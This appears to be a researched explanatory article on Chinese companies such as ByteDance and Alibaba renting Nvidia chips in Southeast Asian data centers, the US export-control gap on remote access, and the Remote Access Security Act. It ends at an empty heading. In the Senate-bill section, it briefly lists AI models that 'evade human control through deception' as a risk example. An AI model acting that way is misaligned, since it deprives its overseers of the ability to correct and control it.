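# Chinese technology companies' use of Southeast Asian data centers to train AI models

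## What the Financial Times reported, and why the practice was legal

On November 27, 2025, the Financial Times reported that some of China's largest technology companies were training their newest artificial intelligence models in Southeast Asian data centers, where they could rent Nvidia chips that US law keeps out of China. According to the newspaper, this broke no rules. US export controls require a government license to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses. For AI chips, the controls depended on where a chip went and who bought it, and largely did not restrict using it over a network, which is called remote access. A bill in Congress and a US rule of November 2026 have since addressed remote access.

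### The report and its sources

The Irish Times carried the Financial Times article in full under the headline *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. The article named Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were training large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in data centers across Southeast Asia. They said offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

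Others familiar with the practice said Chinese companies usually lease data centers that non-Chinese companies own and operate. An operator based in Singapore called this an obvious choice for anyone who needs the best chips, and added that "it's all legally compliant".

Some of the work stayed in China. DeepSeek, which develops cheap and capable models, was training there on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the US bans, and was working with the chipmaker Huawei on Chinese replacements. Chinese companies were also turning to domestic chips for inference, which means running a trained model. They may not move private data out of China, so when a Chinese client wanted a model adapted to its own records, they had to train it there.

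The claim rests on two unnamed people, which is thin sourcing for a claim of this size. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the Financial Times, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters repeated the story in *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) but said it could not immediately verify it. The Financial Times did not link any particular model to a particular site, give the number of chips, or say whether "training" meant building a model from scratch or only the later rounds of refinement, which take far less computing. The Singapore operator is a useful source on the trade but has a commercial interest in calling it legal.

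Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) incorrectly reported that the servers ran on H20 chips. The Financial Times had written only of "high-end Nvidia products", similar to those that large US companies use for training, and had mentioned the H20 to explain when offshore training increased. Semafor's version is also implausible, since a company that goes abroad for the best chips has little reason to use the one Nvidia weakened for China.

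### Why training takes so many chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, described how AI models are trained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A new model is a long series of mathematical operations that at first produces meaningless output. During training, the model processes large quantities of data while an algorithm scores its output and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips working together for several months or more. Developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade.

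A rented cluster abroad can substitute for one at home because engineers can use it remotely. Engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou can send code and data to a cluster in Malaysia and, when the training run ends, copy back the file containing the model's weights.

### What the controls covered

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, when it began requiring a license to send them to China. Its reason was that China's military could use AI for planning, logistics, autonomous systems and weapons design. The same rule restricted the machines used to make such chips.

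A year later BIS widened the controls and restated the technical threshold in terms of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest category covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area was high enough, to prevent buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a forbidden one. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits, and it remained on sale in China until April 2025.

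In a rental, unlike in smuggling, the chips go where the paperwork said they would and stay there. Smuggling is a form of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid, and it normally involves a false statement about where the chips will end up. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists signs of diversion, such as a customer who orders in bulk to a home address or a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run what it is buying.

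### The gap, step by step

In November 2025 the case for legality ran as follows:

1. Shipping an advanced chip to China requires a license, which BIS will presumably refuse.
2. Shipping one to a company anywhere in the world also requires a license if the company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in China.
3. Shipping one to a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no such parent ordinarily requires no license.
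4. A company that sells computing time on chips it owns is not exporting anything to its customer.
5. A Chinese company may therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could neither buy there nor bring home.

The rule on ultimate parents explains why the leases involved non-Chinese owners. Under it, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese and could not have bought the chips without a license. The requirement dates from November 17, 2023, and covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recounts that BIS moved the requirement in January 2025 into a section of the regulations that it then stopped enforcing in part, and that exporters wondered whether the older requirement had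 lapsed too. BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, that it had not.

The legality of the practice depends mainly on the claim that selling computing capacity is not an export. That claim goes back to a letter answering a company's question about how the rules applied to cloud computing. In it, BIS (2009) held that providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not need to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS added that controlled software or manuals sent along with the service still count as exports, and that US persons may not knowingly provide services that assist certain missile programs or chemical and biological weapons.

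That letter concerned a service in which a customer's job moves to whichever machines in a pool are free and the provider cannot see what is running. Leasing a whole data center to one tenant for months is different, and BIS warned in the letter that different facts might bring different obligations. If a Chinese tenant took control of the servers themselves, the arrangement would begin to look like a transfer of the chips to a Chinese company, which requires a license. In the leases the Financial Times described, however, the non-Chinese owner also operated the site. The operator's assurance holds for that arrangement but becomes less secure the more control the tenant has.

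BIS knew of the gap long before the newspaper wrote about it. Its October 2023 rule cited credible public reports of Chinese companies "accessing and operating datacenters" outside China that held controlled chips. BIS did not restrict the practice, as the law firm Covington noted in *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), but it asked the public what rules might be warranted and how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a powerful model.

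One of the replies may help explain why BIS held back. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued that under its existing authority BIS would have to rely on its controls on "U.S. persons", which restrict what American people and companies may do. Such controls do little to restrict a Malaysian data center with no Americans involved. CSET added that they would depend heavily on how well providers checked their customers, since Chinese users could disguise who or where they were.

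### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS tried a different approach in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Most companies from the United States and eighteen allied countries and territories could have avoided this requirement by certifying that they met certain conditions. The strict rules for China did not change.

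BIS would have capped every other country, including Singapore and Malaysia, at 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. It would have presumed approval up to that amount and refused licenses beyond it. A government that gave security assurances could have had its cap raised, up to double. Individual data center companies could also have applied for a separate allowance in each country, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027, if they accepted security conditions and a close review. BIS intended these allowances to lag about twelve months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

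Two provisions came closer to restricting rentals themselves. First, an allied buyer using the exemption had to certify that it would not rent any customer from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a model using more than 10^26 operations in total. Second, if a developer trained a model of that size on controlled chips abroad and kept its weights private, sending those weights to China would have required a license, with a presumption of refusal. Models with published weights were exempt, which would have included Alibaba's open Qwen models.

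The rule would only have narrowed the loophole that the Financial Times said it was designed to close. The ceilings would have limited how many new chips reached Malaysia, and BIS could have attached conditions to each license. But chips already there could have stayed, and smaller training runs fell below the threshold.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the rule's list of allies, and the European Commission objected on behalf of the rest. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. The Trump administration raised both concerns when it dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, though it did not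 formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Because companies never had to comply with the rule, renting remained legal throughout.

### What BIS restricted in May 2025

On the day it dropped the rule, BIS (2025) also issued a policy statement warning that three activities related to training models for Chinese customers might require a license. The first was supplying chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider would use them to train models for a company headquartered in China. The second was changing the use or user of chips that a provider already had, knowing that they would be used for such training. The third was any support by a US person for such training.

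BIS required a license for the activities in those descriptions only when there was "knowledge" that the model would serve a weapon of mass destruction or a military-intelligence use or user. The law firm WilmerHale read the statement the same way in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The requirement therefore applied to training a model for a Chinese military intelligence service, but not to training a commercial chatbot for ByteDance. Without the knowledge condition, the descriptions would have covered nearly everything the Financial Times reported six months later.

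Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a company may not avoid it by declining to look. BIS also said that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List, its list of parties subject to special license requirements, for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. In diversion guidance issued the same day, BIS said it was a warning sign if a cloud provider could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. It also suggested that exporters get written statements from providers that they were not training models for Chinese companies. A cautious exporter might well have refused a sale on that basis. But these were recommendations, and a provider did not break any rule by telling its supplier that it had a Chinese commercial tenant.

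### Did the H20 restriction drive the move?

The two sources said offshore training had increased since the United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025. Reuters reported that Nvidia had warned the restriction would reduce its July-quarter sales by $8 billion. But in mid-July US officials told Nvidia that they would approve H20 licenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025). By August 8 the Commerce Department had begun to issue them, as Reuters reported in *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says* (2025). In return, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, DW reported. It was unclear how many licenses had been issued or for which customers, so supply may have stayed short for some time. When the Financial Times article appeared, the United States had been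 licensing H20 sales for more than three months.

Offshore computing also predates the restriction. At least eighteen months earlier, reports that BIS cited in its October 2023 rule described Chinese companies using controlled chips in data centers abroad. BIS did not name the companies or say that they were training language models, so this is evidence only that they had access to the chips. But BIS was worried enough about training to ask in the same rule how it might regulate cloud providers whose customers were building large models.

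A better explanation is that from October 2022 the best Nvidia chips were available in Singapore but not in Shanghai, whether or not the H20 was on sale. The Singapore operator gave this reason when he spoke of needing the best chips. Losing the H20 for a few months could well have pushed more work abroad, as could pressure from Beijing to use domestic chips, which Semafor mentioned in its own item. The two sources said the work abroad had increased since April, not that it had begun then, and the newspaper gave no figures for the increase.

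## ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia

The best-documented offshore arrangement became public on March 12, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud on a computing cluster in Malaysia. The plan was to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems containing some 36,000 B200 chips. Blackwell is the generation after the H100, and US rules bar its export to China. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but Aolani and Nvidia both commented on it and neither disputed the plan in its published statement.

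### Who would own, run, pay for and use the chips

Aolani would own and operate the servers and rent them to ByteDance. It would buy them for more than $2.5 billion from Aivres, a company that assembles servers around Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, investors including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani had already been leasing servers with H100 chips in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025.

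ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide. It earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Some of the cluster would therefore probably have run finished products, such as ByteDance's video generator Seedance, instead of training new models. ByteDance's planned split between the two uses is unknown.

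Aolani told the Journal that it followed all export control rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. The second point bears on the legal question of who controls the hardware. Nvidia said the export rules are designed to "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries". It also told Tom's Hardware that its finance, compliance and field operations teams clear every cloud partner before the partner receives any products. The Tom's Hardware article, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, described BIS as "on board" in a subheading but quoted nobody from BIS and gave no evidence of the agency's approval.

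It is less clear who would finance the purchase. Tom's Hardware did not say who had made the initial payments, and reported that the source of the remaining money was uncertain. Reuters qualified its reference to the hardware's cost with the phrase "if the plan goes through".

### What the size of the order suggests

Each of the 500 systems was a GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 chips, for a total of 36,000. The hardware's reported cost was more than $2.5 billion, which is at least $5 million a rack, or about $69,000 a chip. The per-chip figure includes the rack's other parts, such as CPUs and networking equipment.

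Aolani told the Journal that it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. The planned cluster would have cost 25 times as much. A cloud company of that size could hardly place such an order before it had customers for it, and its lenders would want to see a signed customer contract first. ByteDance was already renting from Aolani and was involved in the plan, so Aolani was most likely expanding mainly to serve ByteDance.

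The ratio doesn't show whether ByteDance had reserved every chip or only enough to satisfy a bank, who put up the money, or who would control the machines. Aolani has other customers. In September 2026 it announced that it would supply computing to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses (Aolani, 2026).

A young cloud company can also start with one dominant Chinese tenant and later sign other customers. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue from a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, as Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Nscale has since signed deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft.

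### Was the cluster built?

There is no public confirmation that Aolani finished the cluster. Its later announcements suggest that it expanded greatly after March 2026 but had not installed 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia by September.

On September 21, Aolani (2026) announced a collaboration with Nvidia under which it would deploy 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of more than 48,000. That implies a total of about 26,000 before the addition. At the price per chip in the ByteDance plan, the $100 million of hardware Aolani was running in March would amount to fewer than 1,500 chips, so Aolani had installed or ordered far more than that. But 26,000 is about 10,000 fewer than the planned cluster, and it presumably includes the older H100s. The cluster was therefore incomplete, unless Aolani left it out of its total.

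Part of the gap may have been scheduled to close in 2027. YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner in the Philippines, said more than 10,000 chips would go there in the first quarter, which leaves up to about 12,000 for Malaysia. If all of the earlier 26,000 were also in Malaysia, Aolani would then have about 38,000 chips there. Aolani's power figures are consistent with that estimate. The company gave its total capacity as just over 100 megawatts for 48,000 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) put Aolani's Malaysian commitments for 2026 at about 80 megawatts, enough for roughly 38,000 chips at that rate.

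Aolani's September announcement only roughly matches the March plan, and it does not mention ByteDance or establish who the tenant is. The chips Aolani planned to add were Blackwell Ultras, a later version than the B200. Nvidia also agreed to share revenue and support Aolani's credit for the new deployment, so the financing may differ from the March plan's.

Any racks still missing may now be hard to get. In late November 2026, GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia over suspected diversion. The US rule on remote access had taken effect the same month. Aolani's larger plan, to add another 500 megawatts in Malaysia from the second half of 2027, was based on letters of intent it had signed before either event.

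### Similar arrangements

ByteDance has a similar arrangement in Norway, where its Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rents more than 2,000 B200 chips from Nscale. Most of Nscale's revenue came from the Chinese group, but its filings for a US stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

Nscale also has a deal with Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia, and Nscale's leases with Chinese companies total about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Earlier, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection, and The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI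 developer, was using Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

In each of these cases, a Chinese company uses Nvidia chips outside China through another company. These providers range from a new company with one main customer to one preparing to sell shares in the United States.

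In June 2025 the Journal reported an earlier, smaller and more improvised case of offshore training, in which engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers. This is better evidence of training for use in China than the Aolani deal, because the engineers reportedly brought the data from China and planned to take the models back. Like the account of the Aolani deal, it relies on a single newspaper's reporting.

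Malaysian law did little to restrict the practice, as the government's response to the hard-drive story shows. According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law, but added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions. A month later Malaysia began to require a permit for sending advanced US chips onward to other countries, but not for chips that stayed in a Malaysian data center and served a Chinese tenant.

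### Megaspeed and the line between leasing and diversion

A company that buys chips to rent to Chinese customers could also send the chips to China. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may have done so. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on November 16, 2026, gives the history of the case. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.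 The two departments promised to act on any crime that "may have occurred" but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue.

Eleven days after the US statement, Bloomberg reported that restricted chips had reached a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Its reporters found evidence of the chips in loan documents, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the documents listed the rack's serial number. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described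 a server with Blackwell chips at the same site. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that such systems were too big to smuggle.

The serial number is unusually good evidence that someone moved a Blackwell rack to China, but much weaker evidence against Megaspeed. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, notes that Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which would not name the rack's first buyer, and that it is unclear how the rack reached Shanghai. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

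Other reports describe smuggling through data centers in the region. In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had shipped to China from Southeast Asian data centers. An outside observer can't tell whether the owner of a cluster with a Chinese tenant plans to keep it running or dismantle it later. An inspection can confirm where the chips are that day, but the owner can still move them afterward. The reports about Aolani contain no allegation that any of its chips left Malaysia.

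### How much computing Chinese companies rent in the region

No public data show how much of Southeast Asia's AI computing serves Chinese companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, by the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), has the best estimate. Using known owners and tenants, she links 32 percent of the data center capacity now operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is already above 45 percent. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the four-country share would be 63 percent.

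These figures cover all data center capacity, including ordinary servers for shopping or video, and count both Chinese ownership and Chinese use. The Chinese share of the region's advanced AI chips could be higher or lower.

Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas computing makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of Chinese demand for overseas rentals is in Southeast Asia. If the two figures are measured on the same basis, the region supplies around 15 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

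ByteDance accounts for much of the demand, and the Aolani plan is small relative to its spending. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) cites a report that the company planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy them for use in China. Fifteen Chinese banks have pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan that will reportedly finance data centers in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero puts their share at 64 percent, which implies a total loan of almost $30 billion.

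### What rented chips contributed to Chinese models

Chinese models are close to the best in the world. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

Raschka compared benchmark scores and release dates, which reflect everything a developer does, so the comparison can't show whether offshore training kept that gap so small. Isolating the effect of rented chips would require knowing how much of Kimi's training took place abroad and how good the model would have been without it. The Aolani plan doesn't provide that information, since its customer was ByteDance, not Kimi's developer.

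Raschka's own figures also show that access to chips does not by itself determine how far behind a model is. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips freely and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Chinese developers also made progress in other ways. Some used chips in China that had been stockpiled, licensed or smuggled. Many used distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that the spread of distillation could undercut US chip controls, because developers can build on abilities that American rivals have already paid to develop. When OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, the Chinese company Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation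 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The same article contains the most direct evidence that rented computing matters. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said the company expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing overseas. This forecast comes from unnamed people and concerns the pace of releases, not the models' quality. But it suggests that the developer of the leading open-weight model depends heavily on chips outside China. The article does not specify how many of those chips are in Southeast Asia.

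## The Remote Access Security Act and the response in Congress

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad because US law gave BIS power over exports, and BIS did not count selling computing time as an export. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would change that law by giving BIS the power to require licenses for remote access. BIS could decide whether to use that power, and the bill itself would not ban any rental. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. In December, congressional leaders were preparing to pass three other chip bills as part of the annual defense bill.

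### What the bill would change

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access by a foreign person to the list. Under the definition in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which contains the bill's text and the House debate, remote access occurs when:

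- a foreign person uses an item under US export jurisdiction, such as a chip
- the person uses it through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is
- the Secretary of Commerce has determined that such use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

Under the last condition, BIS could not require a license until the Secretary found that the remote access "could pose" a risk. This standard is easy to meet because it requires no evidence of past harm. The Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about any planned rule, including the risk it addressed and its likely economic effects, but would not need their approval.

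The bill would extend the 2018 act's penalties to remote access without setting new amounts. Under that act, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, which could be very large for a contract to rent thousands of chips. BIS could also bar violators from using controlled items remotely or renting them out. The bill's definition includes reckless and negligent access, so carelessness could lead to civil penalties, but the standard for criminal liability would not change.

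BIS could also bring cases against companies outside the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This would address CSET's concern about data centers with no Americans involved.

The bill's definition of remote access does not cover a person using the chips from inside the data center. It might not have covered the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 if they ran their training jobs on site.

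### The House vote

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025. In 2024, he and three colleagues had introduced an earlier version, which WTTL's *China Cloud Access Targeted* described as an attempt to close a loophole that China was exploiting. The Financial Times report came almost eight months after the 2025 introduction and may have helped the bill advance.

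The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0. House leaders then brought it up under suspension of the rules, a procedure for widely supported bills that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. After almost 14 minutes of debate, the House passed it 369 to 22, with all the noes from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Thirty-nine members did not vote. All four members who spoke supported the bill, so the debate does not show why 22 members voted no.

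Lawler argued that export controls were only as strong as their weakest link. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, said he worried about uses including surveillance, automated cyberattacks and AI models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. He said the Commerce Department could require a license for a Chinese company to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center.

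Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, supported the bill but used much of his time to criticize President Trump. He said Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, leaving no clear safeguards against remote access.

No speaker mentioned the Financial Times report or named Alibaba, ByteDance or any other Chinese company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), which four policy advocates and researchers signed in February in support of the bill, cited Tencent's access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese company Datasection. It also cited a different Financial Times story, about the Chinese AI company iFlytek using banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

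### The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

The day after the House vote, BIS filed a rule that made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. It published the rule on January 15 as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would deny licenses for these sales, but it would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, qualified for this review, but the more powerful Blackwell chips did not.

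For each product, such as Nvidia's H200, the rule capped sales to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count began when the product first went on sale in the US. The exporter also had to show that these sales would not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

Other conditions concerned remote access. The Chinese buyer had to screen its users to keep out military users and other prohibited parties. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, the exporter had to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. The buyer also had to agree not to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

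BIS was therefore loosening restrictions on direct sales in the same week that the House voted to let it restrict rentals. The two policies did not formally conflict, because the rule covered older chips and the bill would only have given BIS the authority to act. But together they had the odd result that a data center in Shanghai had to disclose its Chinese cloud customers to obtain H200s, while a non-Chinese operator in Malaysia could ordinarily buy more powerful chips and rent them to ByteDance without that disclosure.

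The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. ByteDance might get a license to put H200s in Beijing, but its Singapore subsidiary was unlikely to get one for the same chips in Malaysia. Renting remained ByteDance's main legal way to use advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia said the H200 licenses granted in May had attracted little interest, and direct H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

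### A narrower bill in the Senate

The House bill went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which handles export controls. Baker McKenzie thought the bill was not politically important enough for the Senate's ordinary procedure but might pass by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Senate did not pass the bill in the months after the House vote, and FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, was still arguing for it in late June. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, which tracks the bill, lists the House vote as the only roll call and Senate passage as pending.

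The committee also has a Senate version, S. 3519, which Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced with two colleagues on December 17, 2025. Its text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), would give BIS much less power than the House bill would.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which sets out specific controlled items |
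| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Services | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Risk test | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

On the House floor, Baumgartner said the bill applied to users from the four countries in the Senate version, but the text before the House had no such limit.

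ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would count as Chinese under the Senate bill because of its ultimate parent, but the bill's risk test would make it harder to restrict an ordinary commercial customer. The bill's examples of serious risk include training models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, carry out automated cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The list is not exhaustive, but training a shopping assistant or a video generator bears little resemblance to these examples. The bill also appears not to cover access from within the United States, where ByteDance has AI teams.

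### Arguments over the bill

The case for legislation depends partly on how much computing Chinese companies rent. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, estimates in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that reported rentals could increase China's access to advanced computing by about 60 percent in 2026. Rentals would then make up about 37 percent of the new total, compared with the Institute for Progress's estimate of 23 percent. Both estimates suggest that rentals matter, but the gap between them shows that their scale is uncertain.

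Supporters also argue that commercial computing helps China's military. The February letter cited a CSET study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts, which found that nearly three-quarters of suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. The study is good evidence that the military buys AI from civilian companies, but it does not show how many of those suppliers trained their products on rented American chips.

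H.R. 2683 itself has drawn little public opposition. Industry groups have instead criticized the chip measures in the defense bill, arguing that they would stifle innovation and help foreign competitors. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) likewise urged Congress to leave those measures out to avoid harming the American chip industry. The same concern applies to rentals, since Nvidia could lose orders like Aolani's if BIS restricted Chinese tenants.

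Those tenants might also turn to Chinese chips, giving Huawei and its rivals more money to improve them. The February letter responds that Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand, and quotes a Tencent cloud executive who called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI. Moonshot also reportedly expected its releases to slow without overseas computing, which supports the same point. The response is strong for the next year or two but weaker over a longer period, since a lasting restriction would give Chinese buyers more reason to invest in domestic chips.

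Cloud companies would also face new costs. For nearly twenty years they have built their compliance systems on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export, and the bill could significantly disrupt those systems, according to Scott Wise of Crowell & Moring. They would need to check customers more carefully and keep records of individual transactions. The bill creates no new controls by itself, which is the letter's response to such concerns, but the bill's purpose is to allow BIS to create them. The Senate version does require the Commerce Department to report on how to reduce compliance costs and protect privacy.

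The most serious objection to the House text is that it is too broad. Besides rented machines, it appears to cover software that people use over the internet, including AI models. IAPS warns that this could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to require a license before Anthropic could provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals, though it was unclear whether existing law covered people who only used the models online. The House bill could settle that question in the government's favor.

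The risk test offers some protection, and Baker McKenzie thinks it suggests the bill might not affect every cloud service. But the Secretary alone would decide whether a use met the test.

The Senate text, by contrast, is too narrow. It covers customers who rent machines and run their own training software, but not those who use a managed service in which the provider runs the machines and supplies the training tools. A Chinese company could avoid the controls by switching to a managed service. IAPS recommends covering both kinds of service while limiting the law to items on the Commerce Control List. That seems better than either existing version because it would cover training on advanced chips without extending to nearly all online software.

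### The chip measures in the defense bill

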